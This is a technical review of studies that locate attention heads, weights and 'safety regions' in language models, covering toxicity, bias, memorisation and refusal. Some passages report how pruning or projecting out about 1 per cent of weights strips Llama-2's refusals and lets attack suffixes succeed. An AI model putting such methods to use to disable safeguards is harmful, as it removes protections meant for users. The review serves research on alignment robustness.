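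*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) shows that a perplexity screen can miss a large loss of memorised text. The researchers trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, turning off as many as possible without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. With 729 heads off, perplexity on separate text from the same source fell from 10.08 to 9.16. They also tested 5,590 passages that the intact model had memorised, meaning that it could read 16 tokens and reproduce the next 16 exactly. The pruned model could complete only 315 of them. When 729 random heads were removed instead, the model could complete 140 passages, but perplexity rose to 147.

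Reciting memorised training text differs from copying text out of the prompt, and the same study suggests that a model can lose one without the other. The researchers removed 558 heads chosen using LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage and often needs a word from earlier in it. Accuracy stayed at 61 per cent, while the number of memorised passages fell to 1,334. The Wikipedia and LAMBADA searches picked different heads, so which heads count as "important for ordinary text" depends on the text used. FASP's protected group is likewise specific to WikiText-2.

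Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to testing copying from the prompt. They pruned the smallest GPT-2 and tested it on the name-completion task mentioned earlier. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then John hands something over, the model should copy "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had traced this ability to 26 heads, including previous-token and induction heads. The table shows three of their twelve pruned models, with perplexity measured on simple children's stories.

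| Version of GPT-2 | Perplexity | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads removed, by weight size | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| 30% of heads removed, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 30% of feed-forward neurons removed, by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% |

The model with the lowest perplexity of the twelve had fallen to roughly chance on the naming task. Its perplexity had doubled, so a strict limit would have rejected it. But the version with neurons removed also had lower perplexity than the one with random heads removed, although it picked the wrong name more than four times out of five with all 26 heads still in place. Similarly, Wang's smallest GPT-2 stopped copying while its perplexity less than doubled.

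Loss of copying is a particular concern for HolisticBias. Its prompts place different descriptions of a person in similar sentences, so the model can treat groups differently only if the description influences the continuation. A head that carries the word "transgender" forward contributes to that difference, even if it would carry "left-handed" forward in the same way. Removing the head would make the continuations for different groups more alike and lower measured bias. Perplexity on WikiText might hardly change, because most of that text doesn't depend on a single descriptive word near the start.

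Neither FASP nor Attention Pruning tests this hypothesis. FASP could easily include a third score that measures how much pruning a head reduces copying on repeated random tokens, and protect the heads that rank high on it, much as Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads by induction score. Researchers who subtract the parameters that ordinary tasks need must also choose which abilities to measure.

### Estimating what the heads have in common

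*CausalDetox* addresses the problem that many heads react to the same features of a prompt. Suppose prompts about immigration often lead to toxic text, and a certain head is active whenever the topic is immigration. The head's activity will predict toxicity even if its output has no effect on the continuation, because the topic is a confounder in the strict statistical sense. Ablating the head would show whether it affects the continuation, but *CausalDetox* ranks heads from recorded activations, so it has to adjust for shared causes by calculation.

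The researchers borrow a measure called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature $Z$ that is either present or absent and a text that is either toxic or not, it is

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(\text{toxic if } Z \text{ is present, and not toxic if } Z \text{ is absent}\big).$$

If 30 of 100 prompts lead to toxic text only when the feature is present, 20 do so either way, and 50 never do, the PNS is 0.30. Necessity alone is the share of toxic texts that would have been harmless without the feature, and sufficiency alone is the share of harmless texts that would have become toxic with it. If the feature is equally common among all three kinds of prompt, necessity is 30 out of 50, or 0.60, and sufficiency is 30 out of 80, or 0.375.

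Nobody can observe the same text with the feature both present and absent, so the researchers use a lower bound that they can estimate from recorded activations. They first train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. It reduces the outputs of all the heads on a text to 32 numbers, which serve as a stand-in for topic, meaning and style. A linear model then predicts toxicity from one head's output together with these 32 numbers. If $a_i$ is the head's contribution to the prediction for text $i$, $b_i$ is the contribution of the shared context (both measured from their averages), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error, the head's score is

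$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + 2a_i b_i\right) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left[(a_i+b_i)^2 - b_i^2\right].$$

The right-hand side compares how much predicted toxicity varies when the prediction includes the head with how much it varies when the prediction uses only the shared context. A head that only reflects the topic should get small coefficients in the linear model and a score near zero.

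The term $2a_ib_i$ partly counteracts this adjustment. Suppose $a_i$ is always 1 or −1 and $b_i$ is always 2 or −2. If their signs are unrelated, the sum $a_i^2 + 2a_ib_i$ averages 1 per text. If their signs agree on three quarters of the texts, it averages 3. A head that tracks the shared context therefore ranks above one that contributes equally to the prediction but doesn't track the context.

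The estimate of context also comes from the heads themselves. If many heads carry information about toxicity, the 32 numbers may reflect toxicity as well as topic and style, and adjusting for them would remove some of the toxicity signal the researchers are looking for.

*CausalDetox* does not claim to have identified the full causal structure of the language model. It offers its measure as a principled way to choose heads, provided the latent-factor model holds, and warns that the chosen heads may differ from the true mechanism if the autoencoder fails to capture the confounders.

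### A head that serves many tasks is a different problem

Even a perfect adjustment for topic and style would leave general-purpose heads in the ranking. If removing a head leaves the model unable to write, all 50 toxic texts in the example become gibberish. If the gibberish is counted as non-toxic, that head gets a PNS of 0.50, well above the 0.30 of the more specific feature. The head scores high because it is necessary for all text, including toxic text, and not because of a common cause.

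The estimate offers some protection that the definition doesn't. It depends on how a head's output varies from text to text, so a head with constant output would score zero even if the model depended heavily on it. This doesn't protect copying heads, because their output varies with the words in the prompt. A head that copies slurs from toxic texts and polite words from polite ones could both predict toxicity well and cause it.

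*CausalDetox* used Vicuna-13B, a chat model, to write toxic and polite versions of sentences from two hate-speech datasets, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. (Two Llama models often refused to write the toxic versions.) The two versions keep roughly the same subject, so a head that responds only to a topic such as immigration should behave similarly on both. But because the prompt for the harmless version asked for politeness, the pairs differ in tone and vocabulary as well as toxicity, and a head that carries vocabulary forward will still behave differently on them.

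### Steering and removing the chosen heads

In its main experiments, *CausalDetox* adds a vector to each chosen head's output, pushing it from the head's average on toxic sentences towards its average on harmless ones. The comparison method ranks heads by how accurately a linear probe detects toxicity from their outputs. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on ToxiGen sentences. A classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1, and a judge model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

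| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 | 1.50 |
| Steer 36 heads ranked by PNS | 0.183 | 13.0 | 1.74 |
| Steer 36 heads ranked by probe | 0.208 | 19.4 | 1.49 |
| Remove 36 heads ranked by PNS | 0.209 | 16.1 | 1.56 |
| Remove 36 heads ranked by probe | 0.239 | 30.5 | 1.53 |
| Steer 72 heads ranked by PNS, at double strength | 0.103 | 21.0 | 0.94 |

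Steering the heads ranked by PNS gave lower toxicity than steering those ranked by a probe in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The fluency results are more mixed than this table suggests. Compared with the intact models, fluency rose in three combinations, stayed the same in two and fell in seven, mostly by small amounts. Two of the researchers also rated 60 outputs from each version of Llama-3-8B without knowing which version had produced them. The share they called toxic fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a drop of about three outputs in 60.

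The lowest toxicity scores again come from models that write badly. On a third dataset, ParaDetox, steering 72 heads in Llama-3-8B at double strength cut toxicity from 0.475 to 0.011 but also cut fluency from 1.47 to 0.45. FASP uses perplexity to measure how well the pruned model predicts human writing, while *CausalDetox* uses it to measure how predictable the generated text is. Repetitive text can score well on the second measure, so the separate fluency rating is useful. Perplexity and fluency gave different results when the 36 probe-ranked heads were removed, as perplexity more than doubled while fluency held steady.

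Steering results give little evidence about whether the heads normally produce toxicity, because steering towards harmless text may work wherever later layers can read the change. Removing heads gives better evidence. Toxicity fell steadily as the researchers removed 6, 12, 24 and then 36 of the heads ranked by PNS, ending 16.4 per cent below the intact model's. Perplexity rose by 24 per cent, although they describe it as staying near its original level. They compared these removals only with removals of probe-ranked heads, so they have no estimate of the effect of removing 36 random heads.

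They did include random heads in a steering test, using a version of the method that builds its vector from the 256 most similar pairs of sentences. Toxicity was 0.173 with heads ranked by PNS and 0.245 with random heads, close to the intact model's 0.250, so the choice of heads clearly matters in this test. A second control is harder to interpret. Shuffling which harmless sentence went with which toxic one eliminated the effect, and the researchers conclude that the pairing is essential. But the formula they give for this control is a plain average of differences, which doesn't depend on how the sentences are paired. Unless the shuffle also brought in different sentences, the vector should have been the same.

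To test general ability, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with eight solved examples in the prompt. At the steering settings used for detoxification, accuracy fell from 51.4 to 46.7 per cent in Llama-3-8B, from 75.0 to 71.5 in Qwen-7B, from 64.3 to 59.7 in Mistral-7B and from 46.0 to 40.5 in Vicuna-7B. They take these small losses as a sign that the heads are specific to toxicity and largely separate from reasoning. For Llama-3-8B, toxicity on ToxiGen fell by 27 per cent and maths accuracy by 9 per cent, so the effect is moderately selective. A test of copying might show a larger loss than the maths test does, which would mean the effect is less selective than these figures suggest.

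### Choosing heads that write toxic words

A more direct approach is to look for heads whose output points towards toxic words. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) did this in Mistral-7B. At its final step, the model computes each token's score using a vector for that token. The researchers listed toxic words from Mistral's own answers and tried to rebuild each head's output as a combination of those words' vectors, adding one word at a time and always choosing the one that best matched what remained unexplained. A head's score is the share of the variation in its output that the toxic words account for.

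They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of other heads, drawn at random from the same layers, ten times. They also counted toxic words that they had not used to choose the heads. The table gives results relative to the intact model, which scores 1, on two sets of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The figures for random heads are medians.

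| Heads reversed | RTP, toxic answers | RTP, random heads | RTP, held-out words | TET, toxic answers | TET, random heads | TET, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Reversing up to 32 randomly chosen heads in these layers doesn't usually reduce toxicity. The held-out toxic words test whether the intervention merely blocks the words on the list. Reversing 16 or 32 of the selected heads made these held-out words rarer too. With eight reversed, they were as common as before on RTP, although the classifier flagged 17 per cent fewer answers.

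Reversing a head changes its output by twice as much as zeroing it would. A reversed head suppresses the toxic words it normally promotes, so toxicity may fall by more than the head originally contributed. Basile and colleagues report no measure of fluency for this experiment either, so they can't rule out that some of the answers counted as non-toxic were incoherent. They did check for side effects in other experiments. When they reversed heads associated with country names, Mistral lost more accuracy on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. When they suppressed colour words in image captions, the captions kept at least 80 per cent of their quality score.

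The selection method could also pick up copying heads. When a prompt contains insults, a head that copies any word will write in the direction of those insults, and toxic words will account for much of its output. The method could also pick up heads that help the model follow instructions. The RTP prompts came with an instruction to complete the text without saying anything nice, so these heads helped make the model toxic.

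Repeating the scoring on harmless prompts would test for copying. A researcher could give the model recipes, build the word list from the ingredients in each prompt, such as flour and butter, and check whether the "toxic" heads also score highly on those words.

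## Subtracting the parameters that ordinary tasks also need

FASP spares the heads that matter most for predicting text and ranks the rest by bias. Set-difference localisation applies a similar idea to individual parameters. A researcher ranks a model's parameters twice, first by how much they matter when the model refuses harmful requests and then by how much they matter when it answers harmless ones, and selects those that rank high only for refusals. This should exclude parameters that both tasks need, such as those for reading an instruction or writing a grammatical sentence.

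*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to find the parameters that contribute only to safety in two sizes of Llama-2 chat model.

### Scoring weights on refusals and on ordinary answers

Wei and colleagues scored individual weights, the single numbers in a model's matrices, although they call them "neurons". Their main score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's loss on a given answer would change if a weight were zero:

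$$I(W_{ij}) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| ,$$

where $D$ is a set of requests with answers and $L(x)$ is the negative log-probability of the answer in example $x$. The other score, Wanda, needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input that the weight acts on:

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2 ,$$

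where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ across all the tokens of the answers. Both scores ignore sign, so a weight that makes refusals less likely can rank as high as one that makes them more likely.

They computed the scores once on 128 of Llama-2's refusals of AdvBench requests and once on 128 ordinary instructions with answers, from a version of the Alpaca dataset without safety-related examples. In each row of each matrix, they took the top $q$ per cent of weights for refusals, $S^s(q)$, and the top $p$ per cent for ordinary answers, $S^u(p)$, and kept the difference:

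$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p).$$

With both thresholds at 5 per cent, 2.41 per cent of the weights remained. About half of the top weights for refusals were therefore also top weights for ordinary answers, compared with one in twenty if the two rankings had been unrelated.

### Removing the weights with and without subtraction

When Wei and colleagues zeroed the top-ranked weights in Llama-2-7B-chat without subtracting those that ordinary tasks also need, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six zero-shot tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained no refusal phrases, so gibberish would also count. They suggest that losing the ability to write grammatically undermines the model's safety mechanisms.

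Subtraction preserved much more of the model's ability. The table shows four of the best settings from a search over many values of $p$ and $q$. An "attack suffix" is a string that Wei and colleagues appended to the request to make the model comply.

| $q$ (refusals) | $p$ (ordinary answers) | Weights removed | ASR, ordinary use | ASR, attack suffix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
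| 2% | 3% | 0.94% | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 6% | 2.10% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

With an accuracy of 0.51 compared with 0.58, the model in the last row has lost about a third of its accuracy above guessing. The model in the first row has lost nothing on these tests and still refuses nearly all harmful requests in ordinary use, but its weakness to attack suffixes is hard to interpret without the intact model's figure. The result for the 13-billion-parameter model is clearer because no suffix worked on it when it was intact. After 0.53 per cent of its weights were removed, the suffixes succeeded on 84 per cent of requests, and the model's accuracy was 0.60.

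Subtraction therefore made the evidence much better, but it does not fully rule out general damage. Five of the six tests were also used in the zero-shot checks on head 2-26 in Llama-2, and such tests can miss a loss of copying. The comparison also does not include removing randomly chosen weights. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues zeroed 10 per cent of the weights at random, which pushed accuracy below 0.5 and made the model noticeably less safe, so untargeted damage can weaken refusals too.

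Subtraction also can't remove every difference between the two datasets. The safety data consist of refusals, which are short and formulaic, while the ordinary data contain hardly any. Weights that help the model write "I cannot" would remain after subtraction even if they had no connection to recognising harm. Subtracting the weights needed for a second comparison set of refusals to harmless questions, such as those whose answers the model can't know, would remove these too.

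### Ten datasets and four methods

If a model has a fixed safety region, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same parameters. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with four published methods. They used ten datasets for each method: the one from its original study and nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels.

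They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parameters that all the regions share divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_0 \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_9|}{|R_0 \cup R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_9|}.$$

Suppose three datasets select the parameters {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 5, 7}. The three regions share three of the seven parameters they cover, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. If parameters 1 and 2 also matter for ordinary tasks, subtracting them leaves one shared parameter out of five, and the IoU falls to 0.20.

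Li and colleagues again used Alpaca to identify the ordinary-task region, and they subtracted that same region from all ten safety regions. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ranges cover different choices of threshold.

| Method | What it selects | IoU before subtraction | IoU after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
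| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.62 | 0.16 |

SafeNeuron has the largest fall, possibly because of its selection rule. It scores each neuron by how much the model's internal representation changes when that neuron is removed, and keeps the neurons that rank high on each of 200 harmful requests. A neuron that is active on all text easily passes this test.

NLSR, a method that selects weights in a small add-on trained for safety, showed the same pattern in other models. Its IoU fell from 0.39 to 0.08 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.45 to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B it started at only 0.01.

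Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive "safety layers". On all ten datasets, they did confirm its preliminary result that middle layers begin to separate harmful from harmless requests. To find where the block ends, SafeLayer scales the weights of candidate layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues didn't have the original code for counting refusals, and they couldn't reproduce the published counts with either keyword matching or a GPT-4 judge. The apparent end of the block also changed with the set of questions. No overlap figure exists for this method.

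### General machinery or borderline weights

The IoU may have fallen because much of the stable "safety region" consisted of general-purpose weights that the model uses for any request. Or subtraction may have left a small set of weights that only just qualify, whose overlap would be low whatever their function.

Some of this follows from the definition. Let $a$ be the share of the parameters common to all ten regions that also belong to the ordinary-task region, and $b$ the same share for the parameters that appear in at least one region. Then

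$$\text{IoU}_{\text{after}} = \text{IoU}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Subtracting randomly chosen parameters would, on average, make $a$ and $b$ equal and leave the IoU unchanged, so the fall shows that ordinary-task parameters are more common among the parameters shared by all the regions than among the rest. Since $b$ can't be negative, $a$ must be at least $1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{after}}/\text{IoU}_{\text{before}}$. For SafeNeuron in Llama-2, this means that at least about 74 per cent of the neurons common to all ten safety regions were also ordinary-task neurons. With both thresholds at 1 per cent, the minimum is about 31 per cent for SNIP and 46 per cent for Wanda.

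This is strong evidence that much of the stable region wasn't specific to safety. But a high rank on both tasks doesn't prove that a weight serves a general function. Suppose a weight needs a score of 10 to join a region. Weight P scores about 30 on every dataset, and weight Q scores between 8 and 12, depending on the dataset. P is in all ten regions, and Q is in about half of them. If P scores high because it is a large number, it will also score high on harmless text. Subtraction then removes P and leaves Q, and the IoU falls, whether or not either weight matters for anything.

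Comparing regions of equal size gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in IoU comes from the region being smaller. For SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU is 0.35 for the top 4 per cent of weights and 0.31 for the top 2 per cent. Subtracting the top 4 per cent for ordinary answers from the top 4 per cent for refusals leaves about 2 per cent of weights, going by the figures from Wei and colleagues, and an IoU of 0.23. A stricter threshold would therefore have caused about 0.04 of the total fall of 0.12. The other 0.08 could come from removing general machinery or from losing weights like P, since a top-2-per-cent region still contains the highest scorers and the region left after subtraction doesn't.

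A baseline matched by score would separate these explanations. For each weight that subtraction removes, the researcher would instead remove a random weight that has the same average safety score but isn't in the ordinary-task region. If the IoU fell just as far, the loss of high-scoring weights would explain the result. If it hardly fell, the stable weights would be connected to ordinary tasks in a way that their high safety scores alone don't explain. If nearly all the highest-scoring weights are in the ordinary-task region, there may be too few others to match, but that would be evidence against a strong safety-only region. Li and colleagues report no such baseline.

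Comparison with chance is less useful here, because ten random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have an IoU of practically zero, and even the subtracted regions agree far more than that. An IoU across ten sets can also be low when the sets share most of their members. If each region had 100 neurons, with 66 common to all ten and 34 found in no other region, the IoU would be 66/406, or 0.16, the same as SafeNeuron's after subtraction. The neurons that remain after subtraction may therefore be mostly noise, or most of each region may be a common core.

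### Different requests or unstable rankings

Some of the disagreement comes from the requests themselves. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and tracked the IoU after subtraction. Adding another PKU-SafeRLHF sample last lowered the IoU by only 3.3 per cent, while adding the original study's dataset last lowered it by 23.7 per cent. The nine samples have almost the same average content, so their agreement is weak evidence that a region would remain stable on new kinds of request.

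Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or violence. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning produced more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, but for SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. SNIP and Wanda may be detecting the vocabulary of each subject, which subtracting general instructions wouldn't remove. Models may also handle different harms with partly different parameters, in which case even a perfect method would find different regions.

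Li and colleagues say their study diagnoses consistency and doesn't refute the effects that the methods had in their original settings. They compared lists of parameters without removing any. A further experiment could ablate the common core that remains after subtraction and, separately, an equal number of parameters identified with only one dataset. Comparing the results would show whether stability is related to refusal.

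### Stable rankings that fail and unstable ones that work

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) provide opposing evidence in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They compared ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number of a layer's output, and then tested the rankings by zeroing rows.

For the general test, they zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. They also measured how well a ranking from 8 text samples agreed with one from 128, where 1 means identical order. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both trace a prediction back through the network to the rows that contributed to it.

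| Ranking method | Agreement between rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Wanda's ranking was almost the same every time, but the rows it ranked as dispensable were essential. Zeroing random rows gave a perplexity of about 762,000. Eswar and colleagues explain that fixed properties of the weights dominate Wanda's scores, so the ranking hardly depends on the text. This makes weight P a realistic concern and may explain why Wanda has the highest IoU in the overlap study. However, Eswar and colleagues summed Wanda's scores over whole rows, whereas Wei and colleagues compared single weights within a row, so the same failure need not occur there.

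In their second test, they tried to make the model refuse more by zeroing rows that promote compliance on harmful requests more than on matched harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows selected with relevance propagation raised refusals of hateful requests from 48.8 to 82.4 per cent, and zeroing those selected with integrated gradients raised them to 84.4 per cent. Yet the top 1 per cent of rows under the two methods overlapped little, with an IoU of 0.059, compared with about 0.005 between relevance propagation and a random selection. Zeroing random rows, with the same number in each layer as in the relevance propagation selection, gave an average refusal rate of 27.4 per cent over three draws, so the choice of rows mattered.

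Two nearly separate sets of rows can therefore have the same effect, and Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal has many sufficient sets. A low IoU doesn't show that a method has found nothing real. This weakens any argument from the overlap study that safety regions don't exist, but Eswar and colleagues varied the ranking method and kept the requests fixed, while Li and colleagues varied the requests and kept the method fixed. Also, making a model refuse more by zeroing rows that favour compliance isn't the same as finding the parts it normally uses to refuse, because there may be many ways to obstruct compliance. Eswar and colleagues say they didn't test whether the rows are necessary for refusal.

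Their method includes a gentler form of subtraction. Set difference drops a weight that is just inside the ordinary-task threshold and keeps one that is just outside it. Eswar and colleagues instead lower each row's score in proportion to its importance for ordinary text:

$$\text{score}_i = C_i - \lambda\, r_i ,$$

where $C_i$ measures how much more the row favours compliance on harmful requests than on harmless ones, $r_i$ is its rank for predicting Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With 2 per cent of rows removed using relevance propagation, raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased refusals of hateful requests from 70.4 to 81.4 per cent and lowered perplexity from 21 to 13. Protecting general machinery made the edit more effective as well as less damaging.

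Like FASP's perplexity screen, the penalty does not catch some losses in performance. At the same setting, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell 21.8 points from 51.0 per cent, although perplexity stayed close to the intact model's. The edited model refused 0.4 per cent of the matched harmless requests, but 78 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that look harmful, up from about 30 per cent.

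### Applying subtraction to attention heads

These results all concern weights, neurons or rows, which are much smaller units than heads. Some of a head's weights may matter only for refusals and others for every task. Subtracting individual weights can separate the two kinds, but a head must be kept or removed whole. Wei and colleagues also found that the top weights for refusals and for ordinary answers overlapped more in attention layers than in feed-forward layers, so heads containing both kinds are probably common.

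They also ranked whole heads by training a linear probe on each head's output to tell harmful from harmless instructions. Probes on more than half of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 heads were over 95 per cent accurate, and the least accurate probe reached 78 per cent. Removing the 10 to 300 heads with the most accurate probes gave a lower attack success rate than set difference did at the same level of general accuracy. If nearly every head carries some information about harm, finding that information in a head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head.

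A more suitable method for mixed heads would subtract directions instead of whole heads. Wei and colleagues did this for weight matrices. They found the main directions of a layer's output on refusals and on ordinary answers, and removed only the part of the refusal output at right angles to the ordinary directions:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W ,$$

where $\Pi^s$ and $\Pi^u$ project onto the main directions for refusals and for ordinary answers. Removing the single most important refusal direction from each matrix without this precaution cut accuracy to 0.38. With it, removing up to six directions raised the attack success rate in ordinary use to 0.71 and left accuracy at 0.59. A researcher could apply the same projection to one head's output and leave its copying or reading work largely alone.

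Stability across datasets is an even weaker test for heads. The heads that Huang and colleagues ranked highest in Llama-2 were largely the same across 50 harmful requests, but heads that do the same thing on every text would also rank consistently. Repeating the ranking on 50 harmless requests and subtracting the heads that reappear would show how much of the consistency is related to harm.

Chance also matters more for heads, because a model has so few of them. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) calls a measure corrected for chance if its expected value for random selections doesn't depend on how many items are chosen. IoU lacks this property. The consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses alongside it, compares two lists of $k$ items from a total of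 $d$ that have $r$ items in common:

$$I_C = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)} .$$

Two lists of 50 heads that share 25 have an IoU of 0.33 regardless of the model's size. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random lists of 50 would share two or three heads on average, and the chance-corrected index is 0.47. In a model with 100 heads, random lists would share 25 on average, so the index is 0.

The choice of harmless data affects which heads remain after subtraction as much as it affects which weights remain. Alpaca consists mostly of short instructions that a model can answer without copying much from the prompt, so a copying head could rank low on it and remain among the candidate safety heads. Adding harmless tasks that depend on copying would help remove such heads.

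## A selective head that carried only general context

A head can pass a comparison with other tasks and still do nothing specific to the task it is named after. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head in Qwen2.5-7B that looked specific to sums about clock times. The paper uses short questions about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and times, and doesn't study refusal. But many studies of safety heads also select them by ablation, so the same mistake is possible there. Arithmetic is easier to test than refusal because each question has one right answer, and a researcher can work out in advance which answer a transplanted activation should produce.

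### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four claims that researchers often run together. A head is necessary for a task if removing it damages the task. To find heads that are necessary for one task in particular, Quirke zeroed each head at every token and computed its selectivity,

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h),$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer on task $f$. If removing a head costs 0.5 nats on dates, 0.1 on times and 0.2 on arithmetic, its selectivity for dates is 0.3.

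Information is decodable from a head if a simple classifier can identify it from the head's output. Quirke's classifier assigns each output to the task whose average output is closest.

Same-prompt repair shows whether the head's output matters at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's. The experimenter zeroes the head at every token, then restores its original output on the same prompt at one of these two sets of tokens. The score is the share of the damage that the restoration undoes.

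Cross-prompt transfer tests what the head carries. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt for one operation, then copies the head's output into the model's run on a target prompt for a different operation. If the head carries the operation, the model should give the answer that the source operation would produce. A head that carries only the prompt's general content could still pass tests of necessity, decodability and repair, because those tests don't move its output to a different prompt.

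### The clock-time head

Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time questions by 1.875 nats, making the right answer about 6.5 times less likely. Among the other tasks, the largest drop was 0.486 nats. The difference, 1.389 nats, is the highest selectivity Quirke reports for any group of five heads.

The leading head in the group is head 0 in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage, compared with 0.06 at the answer positions. The model therefore needs this head while it reads the question, which would fit with the head carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

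Suppose the source prompt is "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" and the target prompt is "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" If the head carries "add", copying its output from the source into the target should move the answer from 11:00 towards 5:00. When Quirke copied the head's output from addition prompts into matched subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than tripled its probability. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

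In the same-computation control, the source and target prompts require the same operation but differ in surface form. The patch therefore had no new operation to transfer, but it still raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats. It also made impossible answers and answers in the wrong format more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the source prompt.

This is unsurprising because the head is in the first layer. It reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them, so its output is little more than a mixture of the words and numbers in the prompt. Copying that output probably brings over both the source's numbers and its "after" or "before".

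Each task had only 25 questions, and Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these transfers, so the head may still carry a little information about the operation. But the rise of 1.209 isn't evidence that it does, because a source with no new operation produced a larger rise.

### How many combinations passed

Quirke screened 18 combinations of model and task, pairing three models with the five kinds of computation and a set of factual questions. Thirteen combinations yielded a group of five heads that Quirke calls cleanly selective, two yielded groups with broader side effects, and three failed. In Mistral, for example, removing the five "arithmetic" heads worsened performance by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 nats on another task.

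Quirke doesn't apply the boundary between clean and broad consistently. Quirke classes Llama's date heads as clean and Mistral's digit heads as broad, but removing the date heads did 60 per cent as much damage to another task as to dates, while the equivalent figure for the digit heads was only 44 per cent.

Selectivity also depended on the measure. The main arithmetic head in Qwen was selective when measured by log-probability. But when Quirke let the model write its answers, removing this head turned 9.2 per cent of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, as well as 10.0 per cent of answers, mostly times, on another task. A head in a refusal study could likewise look selective when measured by first-token probabilities but not by the model's written answers.

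Decodability did little to distinguish the selected heads from others. Classifiers identified the task from the selected heads with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy, but they did as well or better with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The full transfer test, with its controls, covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Quirke lists nine representative heads or groups of heads from six of them. All nine were necessary and decodable. Eight were repairable at the prompt positions, but none of those eight transferred its operation cleanly. The ninth acted only while the model was answering. The table lists the six single heads that passed the repair test.

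| Model and task | Layer and head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer (nats) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0-0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Same-computation control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, digits | 0-5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison | 8-11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | 6-4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
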